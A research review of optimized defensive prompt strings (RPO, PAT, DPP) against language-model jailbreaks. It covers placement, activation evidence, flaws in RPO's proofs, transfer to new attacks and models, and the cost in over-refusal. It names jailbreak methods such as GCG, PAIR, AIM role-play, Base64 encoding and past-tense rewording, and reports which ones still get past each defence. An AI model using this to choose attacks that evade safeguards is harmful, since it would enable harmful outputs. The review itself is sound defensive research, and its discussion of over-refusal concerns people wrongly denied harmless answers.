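A chat model of this kind computes each token's internal state from that token and those before it, so a defensive prefix has the same internal states whatever the user writes next. A suffix's states depend on the whole message, including any attack, and the suffix sits between the attack and the answer. Both differences could make a suffix more effective than a prefix.

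Xiong and colleagues compared the two positions on Llama-2, using three starting texts for each:

| Position | Static GCG, three strings | Average | Adaptive GCG, three strings | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prefix | 5%, 17%, 16% | 13% | 58%, 54%, 59% | 57% |
| Suffix | 4%, 5%, 8% | 6% | 12%, 19%, 15% | 15% |

The suffixes did only modestly better than the prefixes against static attacks, and one prefix matched them. Once the attacker adapted, the prefixes gave no protection compared with the undefended model, on which GCG succeeded for 55% of requests. This is the expected result if the prefixes worked only by disrupting a finished attack string. The suffixes kept most of their effect, which suggests that they did more than that.

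But putting the suffix last is not enough. The RPO suffix also came at the end, yet adaptive GCG succeeded against it on 92% of requests in Xiong and colleagues' tests. Zhou and colleagues report 0% in their own tests, and this conflict makes both numbers hard to interpret. The placement test also can't separate position from wording, because the program searched for different strings in each position. Moving the same string from the end to the front would isolate the effect of position. The test covered only one model and one attack.

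A prefix can also work well. Mo and colleagues' gibberish prefixes nearly stopped static GCG on Vicuna-7B and Llama-2. Adaptive GCG succeeded 23% and 12% of the time, far below the 92% and 36% without a defense. They optimized the prefix against an attack string that kept adapting to it, which may explain why it stayed more effective. But their attack may also have been weaker, since their GCG settings list 100 rounds, compared with 500 steps for Xiong and colleagues.

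### Evidence from inside the model

As a language model reads a prompt, it computes long lists of numbers called activations. Researchers estimate a "refusal direction" by subtracting the average activations for harmless prompts from those for harmful ones:

r = mean(h | harmful) − mean(h | harmless)

Here h is the list of activations at a chosen layer and token. According to *Don't Judge an LLM Only by Its Activations* (2026), Arditi and colleagues showed in 2024 that removing this one direction disables refusal. *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2025) compares h at the last token of the prompt with r, using cosine similarity:

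cos(h, r) = (h · r) / (‖h‖ ‖r‖)

The similarity is 1 if the two vectors point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. It dropped a lot when the prompts contained jailbreaks.

Researchers can also push activations toward refusal by adding a multiple of the refusal direction to h. In *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026), this generally made models refuse prompts they would otherwise have accepted. The effect varied widely between model families and was strongest in Llama models.

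A defensive string might restore the similarity that a jailbreak lowers, which would make the habit explanation measurable. This is only an inference, because these experiments used attack prompts and direct changes to activations, not defensive strings.

The picture is also more complicated than a single direction. *HARC* (2026) separates a harmfulness direction from a refusal direction and describes three patterns:

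- DAN, a role-play jailbreak, suppressed refusal but left the harmfulness signal intact.
- PAIR made the harmfulness signal negative, even though refusal was active.
- CodeAttack suppressed both, so its prompts looked much like harmless ones.

On Vicuna, the RPO suffix helped more against PAIR, where the refusal signal was already active, than against role-play, where it was missing. If the suffix only pushed activations towards refusal, the reverse should have happened. This counts somewhat against the simplest version of the habit explanation, although the comparison is loose because AIM only resembles DAN and the patterns may differ between models.

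*HARC* also reports that, in successful jailbreaks, signs of harm recognition return while the model is answering, but too late to stop the jailbreak. This finding and the forced openings in Prefix Guidance suggest that the first few words of an answer strongly affect the rest. A defensive string that changed only those words could therefore have a large effect on the whole answer.

A defensive suffix might also work through attention, the mechanism by which a model weighs earlier tokens as it processes later ones. *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers* attributes the power of the strongest GCG suffixes to this mechanism. *Don't Judge an LLM Only by Its Activations* cites a 2025 finding that attention moves away from the harmful request as an attack proceeds. The Llama-2 suffix in the wine-stain example mentions "the former user's question", so it might draw attention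 back to the request. This is speculation, but measuring attention with and without the suffix would be straightforward.

The closest measurements on defences concern safety reminders. *How Jailbreak Defenses Work and Ensemble?* (2025) reports tests that asked LLaVA-1.5-13B, a vision-language model, to classify whether it would comply with a request or refuse. Reminders raised the probability of "refuse" for both harmful and harmless requests, without necessarily separating the two groups better. In a hypothetical case, if the probability rose from 60% to 80% for harmful requests and from 10% to 30% for harmless ones, the gap would remain 50 points.

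That looks like a general push towards refusal. Adding noise to the input changed little, which is some evidence against disruption as the explanation, although the requests may not have contained anything as fragile as a GCG string. The result also may not apply to the strings found by Mo and colleagues or Xiong and colleagues, because their searches penalized changes to harmless answers. In addition, the model's prediction of whether it would refuse is not the same as a refusal.

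### The missing control

The simplest way to test for disruption is to replace the defensive string with random text of equal length. None of the three founding papers reports this comparison. *Investigating the Vulnerability of LLM-as-a-Judge Architectures to Prompt-Injection Attacks* (2025) does include similar controls for attack strings that target AI judges, using random text of the same length and the shuffled tokens of a successful attack string.

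For a defensive suffix, a researcher could replay the same jailbreaks with five endings: nothing, random tokens, a neutral sentence, the suffix with its tokens shuffled, and the suffix itself. If A₀, A_random and A_suffix are the success rates with no ending, random tokens and the real suffix, the share of the reduction that random text also achieves is

(A₀ − A_random) / (A₀ − A_suffix)

The polite suffix reduced the success rate of static GCG on Llama-2 from 55% to 4%, a drop of 51 points. If random text reduced it to 10%, disruption alone would account for 45 of those points, or 88%, and the search would have contributed little against this attack. If random text left it at 50%, that share would be only 10%, and disruption would be a poor explanation. The researcher should average over many random strings, since any one might do unusually well or badly by chance.

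The polite suffix happens to be close to the neutral-sentence control because it has no safety content, but the program selected it partly for its effect on refusals. An ordinary sentence of the same length, such as "The library on the corner opens at nine on most weekdays", would be a cleaner comparison. The text from which each search started is another easy option, since the researcher already has it.

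Adding plain harmful requests that the model sometimes answers would help show whether the suffix strengthens the model's habit of refusing or disrupts the attack. The researcher could also record cos(h, r) for every ending. Suppose a jailbreak lowers it from 0.60 to 0.15 and the defensive suffix brings it back to 0.50. If random text does the same, the suffix probably just disrupts the attack. If random text leaves it near 0.15, the content of the suffix matters, and comparing the suffix with a plain paraphrase would show whether the effect comes from its meaning.

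## Does the protection carry over to new attacks and other models?

A defensive suffix is much more useful if it also works on attacks and models that weren't used to optimize it, because people will invent new jailbreaks and a developer may want to protect a model whose weights are secret. Zhou and colleagues use both mathematics and experiments to argue that RPO's suffix does. They write that optimizing for their objective is guaranteed to improve robustness, "even on unseen instructions and attacks". The mathematics doesn't establish this, so the claim depends on the experiments.

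### Four theoretical claims

The theory gives every answer a reward between 0 (harmful) and 1 (safe). Let u_τ(x) be the lowest reward that attack τ can obtain from the undefended model on request x, and d_τ(x) the lowest it can obtain with the best suffix in place. The gain over a set X of n requests is

G = Diff(X, γ(τ), τ) = (1/n) · Σ [d_τ(x) − u_τ(x)]

Here γ(τ) is the suffix optimized against τ, and the last τ is the attack used in the test.

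This version corrects two slips in the printed formulas. The originals take both a maximum and a minimum over the jailbroken prompt, but the maximum only makes sense over the suffix. They also add up the rewards without dividing by n, so 25 requests with a reward of 0.9 each would give an attack success rate of 1 − 22.5, or −2,150%.

The four claims are:

- **Proposition 3.1** (same requests, same attack): G ≥ 0. The suffix never makes things worse.
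- **Lemma 3.2** (new requests, same attack): Pr(G − G_new ≥ ε) ≤ exp(−2nε²). G_new is the expected gain on fresh requests from the same source, and it is unlikely to be much smaller than G.
- **Proposition 3.3** (same requests, new attack ζ): Diff(X, γ(τ), ζ) ≥ G + (1/n) · Σ I[u_ζ(x) < u_τ(x)]. The indicator I is 1 if the new attack is stronger on that request and 0 otherwise.
- **Theorem 3.4** (new requests, new attack): with probability at least 1 − δ, the gain is at least G − √(ln(1/δ) / 2n) + n · p, where p is the probability that the new attack is stronger on a random request.

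Zhou and colleagues give no proof of Proposition 3.1. It is true if the search finds the best suffix and "no suffix" is one of the options. The actual program changes one token at a time, lowers the safe loss instead of raising the reward, and always returns 20 tokens, so it could end on a suffix that does harm. The formula also allows a different best suffix for each request, while RPO returns one suffix for all requests.

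Lemma 3.2 has a similar problem. The bound is valid for a suffix chosen before anyone draws the requests, but RPO chooses the suffix because it works on those very requests. A standard correction accounts for every string the search could have chosen. With 25 requests, 95% confidence and 32,000²⁰ possible strings, the margin of error becomes

√((ln 20 + 20 · ln 32,000) / 50) ≈ 2.05

Since the gain can't exceed 1, this guarantees nothing. Even without the correction, the margin is √(ln 20 / 50) ≈ 0.24, so a measured gain of 50 percentage points would guarantee a true gain of only about 26 points. Cutting the margin to 5 points would take about 600 requests. The suffix probably overfits much less than the worst case allows, but this needs to be tested.

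### Where the claims about new attacks fail

For a new attack ζ, the paper defines the gain as

Diff(X, γ(τ), ζ) = (1/n) · Σ [d_τ(x) − u_ζ(x)]

The undefended model faces the new attack, but the defended model faces only the old one. Suppose a suffix works well against the old attack and does nothing against the new one:

| Reward on one request (invented) | Old attack τ | New attack ζ |
|---|---|---|
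| Without the suffix | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| With the suffix | 0.9 | 0.1 |

By the paper's definition, the gain against the new attack is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8. The real gain is 0.

Proposition 3.3 is false even for this odd quantity. For example, on a single request, the undefended model's reward could be 0.2 under the old attack and 0.6 under a weaker new one, with a defended reward of 0.9 under both attacks. The gain is then 0.7 for the old attack and 0.3 for the new one. Because the new attack is weaker, the indicator is 0, and the proposition's inequality becomes 0.3 ≥ 0.7. The proof is correct until its last line, which replaces the difference u_τ − u_ζ, here −0.4, with an indicator that can't be negative.

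Theorem 3.4 contains the same mistake and another one. Its proof gives the average of the indicator as n · p, but the correct value is p. With 25 requests and a 20% chance that the new attack is stronger, n · p is 5. A suffix with no measured gain would then be guaranteed to lower the attack success rate by at least 476 percentage points. Replacing n · p with p removes this absurd size, but the guarantee still wrongly improves as stronger attacks become more likely. Below the theorem, Zhou and colleagues write that protection may degrade in that case, which is surely what they meant. The final version of the paper contains no correction.

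Something similar is true, but it is less useful. For any fixed suffix,

ASR(new attack) ≤ ASR(old attack) + q

where both rates are for the defended model, and q is the share of requests on which only the new attack gets past the defence. To estimate q, a developer has to run the new attack against the defended model, which already answers the question.

An attack's success rate against an undefended model is a poor guide to its success rate against a defended one. In the JailbreakBench tests on Vicuna-13B, PAIR succeeded on 82% of requests without a defence and the AIM role-play template on 79%. With the RPO suffix, PAIR succeeded on 16% and AIM on 70%, so AIM succeeded and PAIR failed on at least 54% of requests.

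### RPO on HarmBench

The RPO paper's best evidence on new attacks is a test on HarmBench. Zhou and colleagues took the six text attacks with the highest average success rates on that benchmark. Two of them, GCG and PAIR, had also been part of the search for the suffix. The four new ones were AutoDAN, TAP, a few-shot attack and Persuasive Adversarial Prompts (PAP). In the few-shot attack, a language model writes prompts based on examples that worked before. In PAP, a model rewrites the request using persuasion techniques.

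| Model | GCG | PAIR | Average of the four new attacks | Average of all six |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-13B | 65.6% | 50.3% | 43.0% | 48.0% |
| with RPO | about 18% | 32.5% | 31.9% | 29.6% |
| Llama-2-7B | 31.9% | 9.4% | 4.2% | 9.7% |
| with RPO | 6.7% | 5.0% | 2.0% | 3.2% |
| GPT-3.5 | 42.6% | 36.3% | 21.1% | 27.2% |
| with RPO | 9.3% | 29.4% | 18.0% | 18.5% |
| GPT-4 | 22.3% | 33.8% | 14.8% | 19.2% |
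| with RPO | 9.0% | 31.2% | 13.5% | 15.7% |

The suffix lowered the success rate in 23 of the 24 combinations of attack and model, and the other was already at zero. This consistency suggests a real effect. But on every model except Vicuna, nearly two-thirds of the reduction came from GCG, which a perplexity filter can stop without any search. On GPT-4, the success rates of the four new attacks together fell by little more than one percentage point.

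The suffix protects less well against an attacker who picks the best method. The most successful attack on GPT-4 was TAP, whose success rate fell from 37.6% to 35.8%. On Vicuna it was AutoDAN, whose success rate fell from 65.9% to 59.5%. AutoDAN builds on handwritten role-play templates, so this result is consistent with the suffix's weakness against AIM on the same model. The protection transferred best to the few-shot attack on Vicuna, where the success rate fell from 32.2% to 13.0%.

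### Why HarmBench looks so different from JailbreakBench

On JailbreakBench, the suffix cut PAIR's success rate on GPT-4 from 50% to 6%. With the same suffix, attack and model, the rate on HarmBench fell from 33.8% to 31.2%, a difference of about ten requests in 400, which could be chance. Zhou and colleagues attribute the smaller gains on HarmBench to new attacks and new kinds of request, but PAIR wasn't new, so only the new kinds of request could explain this result.

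Half of HarmBench's text requests ask for copyrighted material or come with a specific context, and the search included neither type. The suffix may have done nothing for these requests while still removing 88% of PAIR's successes on plain requests, as it had on JailbreakBench. In that case, if half of PAIR's successes without the suffix came from plain requests, its overall rate would have fallen to about 19%. The rate ended at 31.2%, which would require only about 9% of those successes to have come from plain requests. Such a small share seems unlikely, even though contextual requests are easier to attack.

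Differences between the judges may explain more. Llama Guard, which scored the JailbreakBench answers, misses far more harmful answers than the HarmBench classifier does. If it misses the same share with and without the suffix, the relative reduction is unaffected. But the suffix might change how harmful answers look, for example by adding a disclaimer at the start. In *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?*, similar additions often caused chat models acting as judges to miss harmful answers, but had little effect on the HarmBench classifier. If they also cause Llama Guard to miss more harmful answers, the JailbreakBench result overstates the protection. Running the HarmBench classifier on the stored JailbreakBench answers would settle this with little effort.

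Neither test included JailbreakBench's random-search attack, which *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) lists among the benchmark's four baselines. The attack starts from a suffix that already worked on another request, so testing against it would also show whether RPO can withstand an attack that transfers from one request to another.

### Independent tests of the RPO suffix

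Xiong and colleagues downloaded the suffix the RPO team released for Llama-2-7B and replayed six static attacks. The average success rate fell from 51.5% to 16.8%. Almost half of this reduction came from the Base64 attack, where the scoring is doubtful. Without Base64, the average fell from 42.0% to 20.2%.

The suffix stopped about half of the successful attacks in a test that its inventors didn't run. The two attacks that still succeeded most often, ICA (42%) and AutoDAN (28%), were not used in the search for the suffix. GCG was used in the search and still succeeded on 19% of requests, compared with 6.7% on HarmBench and 0% on JailbreakBench. GCG's success rates without the suffix differed just as much (55%, 31.9% and 2%), partly because Xiong and colleagues removed Llama-2's default system prompt. The suffix removed 65% of GCG's successes in their test and 79% on HarmBench, so the two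 results agree reasonably well.

The results for Starling-7B, by contrast, conflict: GCG succeeded on 78% of requests despite the released suffix, compared with 4% in the early version of the RPO paper. The suffix was optimized on Starling itself, so this didn't even test transfer between models. The released suffix may not be the one from the early experiments, but the conflict makes the early results weak support for the claim that RPO works on poorly protected models.

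DPP has had less testing of this kind. Xiong and colleagues claim that it generalizes to other models, meaning that the search also works on Mistral, where they ran it again and got a different sentence. They did test the finished suffixes on JailbreakBench's requests. On Mistral, the attack success rate fell from 41% to 1%, about the same as with the handwritten Goal Prioritization text. Llama-2 already resisted these requests, so its results are not very informative. The Mistral figure has the same phrase-matching problem as the earlier ones.

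### PAT on other open models

Zhou and colleagues suspected that PAT would transfer poorly because its search uses only a GCG-style attack. The published results don't show this.

Mo and colleagues computed one prefix on each of four open models (Vicuna-7B, Llama-2-7B, Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B) and tested every prefix on every model against GCG, ICA and PAIR. All prefixes reduced the attacks' success rates on all models. The prefix from Llama-3 cut GCG's success rate on Vicuna from 92% to 2%, compared with 1% for Vicuna's own prefix. It worked nearly as well even though Llama-3 splits text into tokens differently, so Vicuna doesn't receive the same 15 tokens that the search selected.

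Arbitrary added text probably would not have disrupted the GCG strings on Vicuna, since a handwritten reminder left GCG's success rate at 91% in the early version of the same paper. Something about the optimized text must have mattered, and it carried over from one model family to another.

Each model still did best with its own prefix. Transfer was better between Llama-2 and Llama-3 than between other pairs, which Mo and colleagues tentatively attribute to similar architectures and training data. A developer who has to use a surrogate should probably choose one closely related to the protected model.

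### PAT on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4

On OpenAI's models, Mo and colleagues tested their joint Vicuna prefix against the five attacks from their main experiments and then against five older ones:

- AIM, the role-play template.
- Prefix injection, which dictates a gleeful opening for the answer.
- Refusal suppression, which forbids apologies and words such as "cannot".
- Requests encoded in Base64.
- Requests translated into Bengali.

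These are the average success rates for each group:

| Defence | GPT-3.5, main attacks | GPT-3.5, older attacks | GPT-4, main attacks | GPT-4, older attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 42.2% | 18.8% | 15.2% | 8.8% |
| In-context defence | 6.2% | 8.6% | 5.4% | 2.0% |
| Handwritten reminder | 6.4% | 4.8% | 4.2% | 2.2% |
| SmoothLLM | 7.8% | 5.8% | 2.4% | 5.0% |
| PAT | 2.6% | 1.4% | 0.8% | 0.8% |

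PAT has the lowest average attack success rate in every column, and its prefix was optimized on much smaller models from other developers. But the handwritten reminder, which needs no surrogate model or search, achieved most of the same reduction. On GPT-4, PAIR's success rate fell from 34% to 2% with PAT and to 4% with the reminder, while TAP's fell from 20% to 2% with either.

PAIR's success rate against undefended GPT-4 was almost the same in both teams' tests, 34% here and 33.8% on HarmBench, but PAT cut it to 2% and RPO only to 31.2%. PAT's string may be better, but it is more likely that the prompts in this test were easy to stop, since even the weakest of the four defences brought PAIR down to 7%. Mo and colleagues used plain AdvBench requests and counted only answers rated 10 out of 10 as successes, so a slightly more cautious answer was enough for an attack to fail. Running both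 strings on the same HarmBench prompts would show which transfers better.

Among the older attacks, PAT's largest advantage is on Base64. On GPT-3.5, PAT reduced the success rate from 32% to 2%, while the reminder reduced it to 13% and in-context defence to 27%. Mo and colleagues think their prefix works across languages and encodings because it is gibberish instead of plain English.

The scoring could also have produced this advantage. They describe judges only for the five main attacks, and if they used phrase matching for the rest, the results for Bengali and Base64 are doubtful. A refusal in Bengali contains none of the English phrases on their list, so it would count as a successful attack. A prefix that only made the model reply in English would then appear to stop the attack. The list also includes "It seems", so a reply to a Base64 prompt that began "It seems you have sent an encoded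 message" would count as a refusal.

AIM succeeded on at most 10% of requests to these two models without any defence, so the drop to 1% is weak evidence that the defence stops role-play attacks. A test on Vicuna, where AIM defeated the RPO suffix, would have been more informative, but Mo and colleagues tried the older attacks only on OpenAI's models.

### Newer attacks and models

All the models in these transfer tests date from 2023 or 2024, but researchers still use the strings for comparison. *Reactivating Alignment* (2026) includes RPO among its baseline defences and describes it as strong and needing almost no extra compute. *TAO-Attack* (2026), which presents a newer attack related to GCG, reports success rates of 92% against RPO and 80% against PAT, apparently with the defensive string in place during the attack's search. *AlcaTRAz* (2026) instead uses genetic programming to find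 a set of character edits for the user's message, and a single set works across the models in its tests without another search.

Reasoning models, which write out a chain of thought before they answer, are a harder case for defensive strings. None of the three founding papers tested one. The nearest evidence comes from *How Few-shot Demonstrations Affect Prompt-based Defenses Against LLM Jailbreak Attacks* (2026), which tested role-oriented and task-oriented safety prompts, apparently handwritten, on Alibaba's Qwen3-8B. The table converts its safety rates into the share of unsafe answers under jailbreak attacks:

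| Model | No defence | Role-oriented prompt | Task-oriented prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 24.4% | 1.2% | 6.9% |
| Qwen3-8B, thinking mode | 48.0% | 9.2% | 22.6% |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 13.5% | 4.5% | 7.3% |

Added defensive text still clearly helps a 2025 model, even in thinking mode. But thinking mode doubled the share of unsafe answers without a defence and more than tripled it with either defensive prompt.

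Optimized strings might lose more than handwritten ones. RPO and PAT search for text that makes a refusal likely as the very next thing the model writes. A reasoning model first writes a chain of thought z, so the probability of the refusal becomes

p(r | x, s) = Σ p(z | x, s) · p(r | x, s, z)

where the sum covers every possible chain of thought. A string could make "I'm sorry" very likely immediately after the prompt and still have little effect on what the model concludes several hundred tokens later. A handwritten instruction at least gives the model something to reason about. A developer could instead run the search on the reasoning model and measure the loss after sampled chains of thought, but each candidate string would then need several long answers instead of one short calculation.

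Diffusion language models raise a similar problem because they fill in many positions of an answer at once instead of writing from left to right, so they need not generate a refusal's opening words first. *The Devil behind the mask* (2025) applied the released RPO suffix to such models.

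## What does a defensive string cost in helpfulness and computing?

A developer adds a defensive string to every message, and almost all messages are harmless. Any damage to ordinary answers therefore reaches far more users than any attack does. The three founding papers look for such damage with general tests of ability:

- MT-Bench has 80 two-part questions in eight areas, such as writing, maths and coding. GPT-4 grades each answer from 1 to 10, and the score is the average.
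- MMLU, the multiple-choice exam, gives the percentage of correct answers. Guessing would earn about 25%.
- AlpacaEval has 805 instructions. Its win-rate is the percentage of cases in which a judge model prefers the tested model's answer to that of a reference model. Xiong and colleagues used Davinci003, an OpenAI model from 2022, as the reference.

None of these tests measures over-refusal well, because few of their questions sound dangerous. If a string makes a model refuse half of all harmless questions that mention poison, weapons or hacking, and such questions make up 1% of a test, the refusal rate rises by only half a percentage point. A refusal also lowers the score just as a poor answer does, so you can't tell from the score alone which one happened.

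### Scores with and without the string

Zhou and colleagues tested Robust Prompt Optimization (RPO) and Mo and colleagues tested Prompt Adversarial Tuning (PAT) on both MT-Bench and MMLU:

| Protected model | String | MT-Bench, without → with | MMLU, without → with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-13B | RPO | 6.57 → 5.96 | 50% → 49% |
| Llama-2-7B | RPO | 6.18 → 6.05 | 46% → 46% |
| GPT-3.5 | RPO | 8.32 → 7.81 | 68% → 66% |
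| GPT-4 | RPO | 9.32 → 9.20 | 85% → 85% |
| Vicuna-7B | PAT | 6.55 → 6.68 | 51.2% → 50.9% |
| Llama-2-7B | PAT | 6.75 → 6.78 | 50.5% → 50.2% |
| GPT-3.5 | PAT | 8.39 → 8.06 | 64.6% → 60.8% |
| GPT-4 | PAT | 9.32 → 8.77 | 78.8% → 77.3% |

Zhou and colleagues call the MT-Bench losses small, but the loss on Vicuna-13B put it below undefended Llama-2-7B, a model about half its size. Since the score averages 160 answers, a loss of 0.61 could come from a slight decline in every answer or from about a dozen answers that fell from 9 to 1. The second would be more worrying, because those answers might be refusals or confused replies to the gibberish suffix.

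The PAT prefix slightly raised the MT-Bench score on both open models. Mo and colleagues believe that it improves the models' logic, because coding and reasoning scores rose while science and humanities scores fell. Chance is a simpler explanation for a gain of 0.13. The two teams' scores for undefended Llama-2-7B differ by 0.57, more than four times that gain. In the checklist at the end of their paper, Mo and colleagues write that the error bar is very small, but it is unclear how they know, since they also write that repeating the attacks would take too much computation.

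On OpenAI's models, PAT's prefix did reduce helpfulness, probably because the search computed the benign loss on two Vicuna models and so penalized damage only to Vicuna's answers. The drop was smaller with PAT than with RPO on GPT-3.5 (0.33 against 0.51), as might be expected from PAT's use of harmless questions, but larger on GPT-4 (0.55 against 0.12).

The handwritten reminder stopped nearly as many attacks on GPT-4 as the optimized prefix did, so helpfulness might be the best reason to prefer the prefix. Mo and colleagues report that the reminder cut GPT-4's MT-Bench score from 9.32 to 6.28. This is hard to believe, because it would put GPT-4 below Vicuna-7B, a small open model that scored 6.58 with a reminder, even though GPT-4's exam score fell only to 75.2%. The result needs to be repeated before anyone relies on it.

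### The best of three searches

Xiong and colleagues report these win-rates for Defensive Prompt Patch (DPP) and its competitors:

| Defence | Llama-2-7B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 81.37 | 90.31 |
| DPP | 82.98 | 75.06 |
| RPO | 79.23 | not tested |
| Self-Reminder | 64.84 | 88.82 |
| Default system prompt | 64.35 | 84.97 |
| DRO | not tested | 85.07 |
| Goal Prioritization | 34.29 | 56.59 |

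DPP's win-rate of 82.98 on Llama-2, which suggests no loss of helpfulness, comes from the best of three searches that began from different handwritten texts. The other two suffixes scored 74.63 and 70.65, and the average of all three, 76.09, is about five points below the undefended model. Xiong and colleagues probably chose the headline suffix by its win-rate. If so, they used the same test to select the suffix and to measure it, which favours lucky results. A developer should choose among suffixes on one set of instructions and report the win-rate on another.

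The apparent gain of 1.6 points over no defence is also within sampling error, since a win-rate near 81 on 805 instructions has a 95% margin of almost 3 points. The suffix's instruction to give "a thorough response" may also produce longer answers. Xiong and colleagues found that Llama-2's win-rate rose from 70.77 to 81.37 when they raised the limit on answer length from 300 to 1,000. Longer answers could therefore raise the win-rate enough to hide other damage caused by the suffix.

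The suffix with the lowest win-rate, 70.65, also had the lowest average attack success rate (ASR), 2.5%. Because it is the near-paraphrase of Self-Reminder, comparing the two is a fairly direct test of what the search adds to a handwritten sentence. Self-Reminder did worse on both measures, with a win-rate of 64.84 and an ASR of 6.3%.

With the suffix, the share of instructions on which Mistral failed to beat the reference rose from about 10% to 25%. The search for this suffix gave refusal ten times the weight of helpfulness. A lower weight for refusal, like a higher α in PAT, might have preserved more of the win-rate. Xiong and colleagues argue that the much lower ASR justifies the loss, but their judge counted apologies as refusals, and the suffix tells Mistral to apologise. If Mistral also apologised in response to harmless requests, the apologies would lower both the ASR and the win-rate.

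Goal Prioritization did worst on both models. Llama-2 lost about two-thirds of its comparisons with a model from 2022 when it used this defense. Excessive caution may partly explain this, but the defense's prompt also instructs the model to write out "internal thoughts" about safety before each answer. A judge that saw those thoughts might have marked down answers that were otherwise fine.

Even a good win-rate can conceal a decline, because Davinci003 is a weak opponent. An answer can become noticeably worse and still beat it.

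### Harmless questions that sound harmful

XSTest tests for over-refusal using safe prompts that resemble unsafe ones. None of the three founding papers used it. Zhou and colleagues state that their suffix causes no unnecessary refusals, but they give no refusal rates for harmless requests. However, JailbreakBench, which they used for their main results, includes 100 such requests.

Hazimeh, Abdelraheem and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Prompt*, tested RPO on XSTest as a baseline for their own defence. They used three diffusion language models, and compared the refusals with those on three ordinary benchmarks of science questions, maths problems and programming tasks:

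| Model and defence | Refusals on XSTest | Refusals on ordinary benchmarks | Average ASR |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaDA, none | 12.22% | 0.00% | 63.29% |
| LLaDA, RPO | 28.33% | 0.19% | 43.46% |
| LLaDA, Self-Reminder | 20.56% | 0.93% | 28.41% |
| LLaDA 1.5, none | 10.00% | 0.00% | 61.05% |
| LLaDA 1.5, RPO | 28.33% | 0.74% | 42.53% |
| LLaDA 1.5, Self-Reminder | 20.56% | 0.56% | 26.62% |
| Dream-7B, none | 28.33% | 1.11% | 44.27% |
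| Dream-7B, RPO | 57.97% | 5.59% | 17.34% |
| Dream-7B, Self-Reminder | 27.49% | 2.62% | 13.86% |

RPO more than doubled refusals on XSTest for every model. But the two LLaDA models refused fewer than 1% of questions on the ordinary benchmarks, so someone who tested only maths and programming would have concluded that the suffix was harmless.

The percentages for LLaDA fit a sample of 180 prompts. That would mean refusals rose from 22 to 51, far more than chance would produce. The Dream figure is less certain because no whole number of refusals out of 180 gives 57.97%. The calculation may have left out some answers.

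Self-Reminder had a lower average ASR than RPO on all three models and caused fewer refusals on XSTest, though it caused slightly more on LLaDA's ordinary benchmarks. This is a poor result for RPO, an optimized string, but it may not apply to the models in the original papers, which generate text from left to right. Testing RPO, PAT and DPP on XSTest with the models they were optimized for would take little compute and be more informative.

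The increase in over-refusal fits the earlier finding that safety reminders made a vision-language model more likely to refuse both harmful and harmless requests. Models often tend to refuse harmless questions that sound dangerous, and a suffix could strengthen that tendency. The increase also contradicts the idea that a suffix optimized only on harmful requests doesn't affect responses to harmless ones because the model has no tendency to refuse them.

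Safety-trained models may have little room for more caution. *How Few-shot Demonstrations Affect Prompt-based Defenses Against LLM Jailbreak Attacks* reports that Pangu-7B, a small Huawei model, refused 78% of XSTest prompts under jailbreak attacks, and describes Llama-2-7B as similarly prone to over-refusal. The 78% figure exaggerates over-refusal because XSTest also contains harmful prompts that a model should refuse, and the jailbreaks may have made harmless prompts look suspicious.

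### A million messages

The acceptable rate of over-refusal depends on how rare attacks are. Suppose a chatbot receives a million messages, of which 1,000 are jailbreaks. If a defensive string cuts the ASR from 50% to 6%, as RPO did for one attack on GPT-4, the number of harmful answers falls by 440, from 500 to 60. If the string also makes the model refuse an additional 1% of harmless messages, it blocks 9,990 good answers, or about 23 for each harmful one it prevents.

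With π for the share of jailbreaks, ΔASR for the reduction in their success rate and Δr for the increase in refusals of harmless messages, the ratio is

harmless answers lost per harmful answer stopped = (1 − π) · Δr / (π · ΔASR)

The result changes a lot with the assumptions:

| Assumed effect of the string | Harmful answers stopped | Harmless answers lost | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASR 50% → 6%, 1 point more refusals on all harmless messages | 440 | 9,990 | 23 |
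| ASR 50% → 6%, 16 points more refusals, but only on the 1% of harmless messages that sound dangerous | 440 | about 1,600 | 3.6 |
| ASR 33.8% → 31.2%, 1 point more refusals on all harmless messages | 26 | 9,990 | 384 |

The second row uses roughly the increase that Hazimeh and colleagues measured on LLaDA. The third uses the much smaller benefit that Zhou and colleagues found for the same attack on GPT-4 with HarmBench's requests. If only one message in ten thousand were a jailbreak, all three ratios would be about ten times as high.

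A ratio of 23 may be acceptable, because a user who gets an unnecessary refusal can often rephrase the question, while a harmful answer might help someone hurt people. But blocking a harmful answer is worth much less if anyone could find it with a search engine. The users who are wrongly refused may also be those with a serious reason to ask, such as a nurse with a question about overdoses.

The calculation also shows that a developer needs to detect very small effects. If the refusal rate rose by 0.1 percentage points across all harmless messages, 999 more of them would go unanswered, which is more than twice the number of harmful ones stopped in the first row. To be 95% confident that the refusal rate is below 0.1%, a developer would need to test about 3,000 harmless prompts with no refusals, far more than the 80 questions in MT-Bench.

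### Protecting only long messages

Adding the suffix to fewer messages would preserve more helpfulness and use less computing. Zhou and colleagues suggest adding it only to longer messages, since the model sometimes comments on the suffix when replying to short ones. They argue that this would lose little protection because stronger attacks also make messages longer.

Role-play stories and most attack prompts written by another model are long, but some effective attacks are short. Encoding a request in Base64 makes it only about a third longer in characters. Another attack puts the request into the past tense, as if asking about history. On LLaDA, Hazimeh and colleagues found that the past-tense attack succeeded 50.29% of the time without a defence and 10.86% with RPO. For plain harmful requests with no jailbreak, the rate fell from 13.89% to 4.44%. A rule that leaves the suffix off short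 messages could remove this protection against both past-tense and plain harmful requests.

An attacker could also find the threshold by trial and error and then stay below it, while someone who pastes in a long contract and asks for a summary would still receive the suffix. A readable string might work better, since a model should be less likely to mistake an ordinary sentence for a typing error. Zhou and colleagues mention readable strings as future work, and DPP's suffixes are readable.

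### Computing

The running cost is small. RPO adds 20 tokens to each message and PAT adds 15. At an assumed price of $1 per million input tokens, adding 20 tokens to each of a million messages would cost $20. A prefix can require even less computing than a suffix, because if only fixed text comes before it, the server can compute the prefix's internal states once and reuse them. The server has to process a suffix anew each time.

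The string's effect on the length of answers could matter more than its own length. If DPP's request for a thorough response made a 300-token answer 10% longer, it would add 30 tokens, which is more than the suffix contains. Providers also usually charge more for output tokens than for input tokens.

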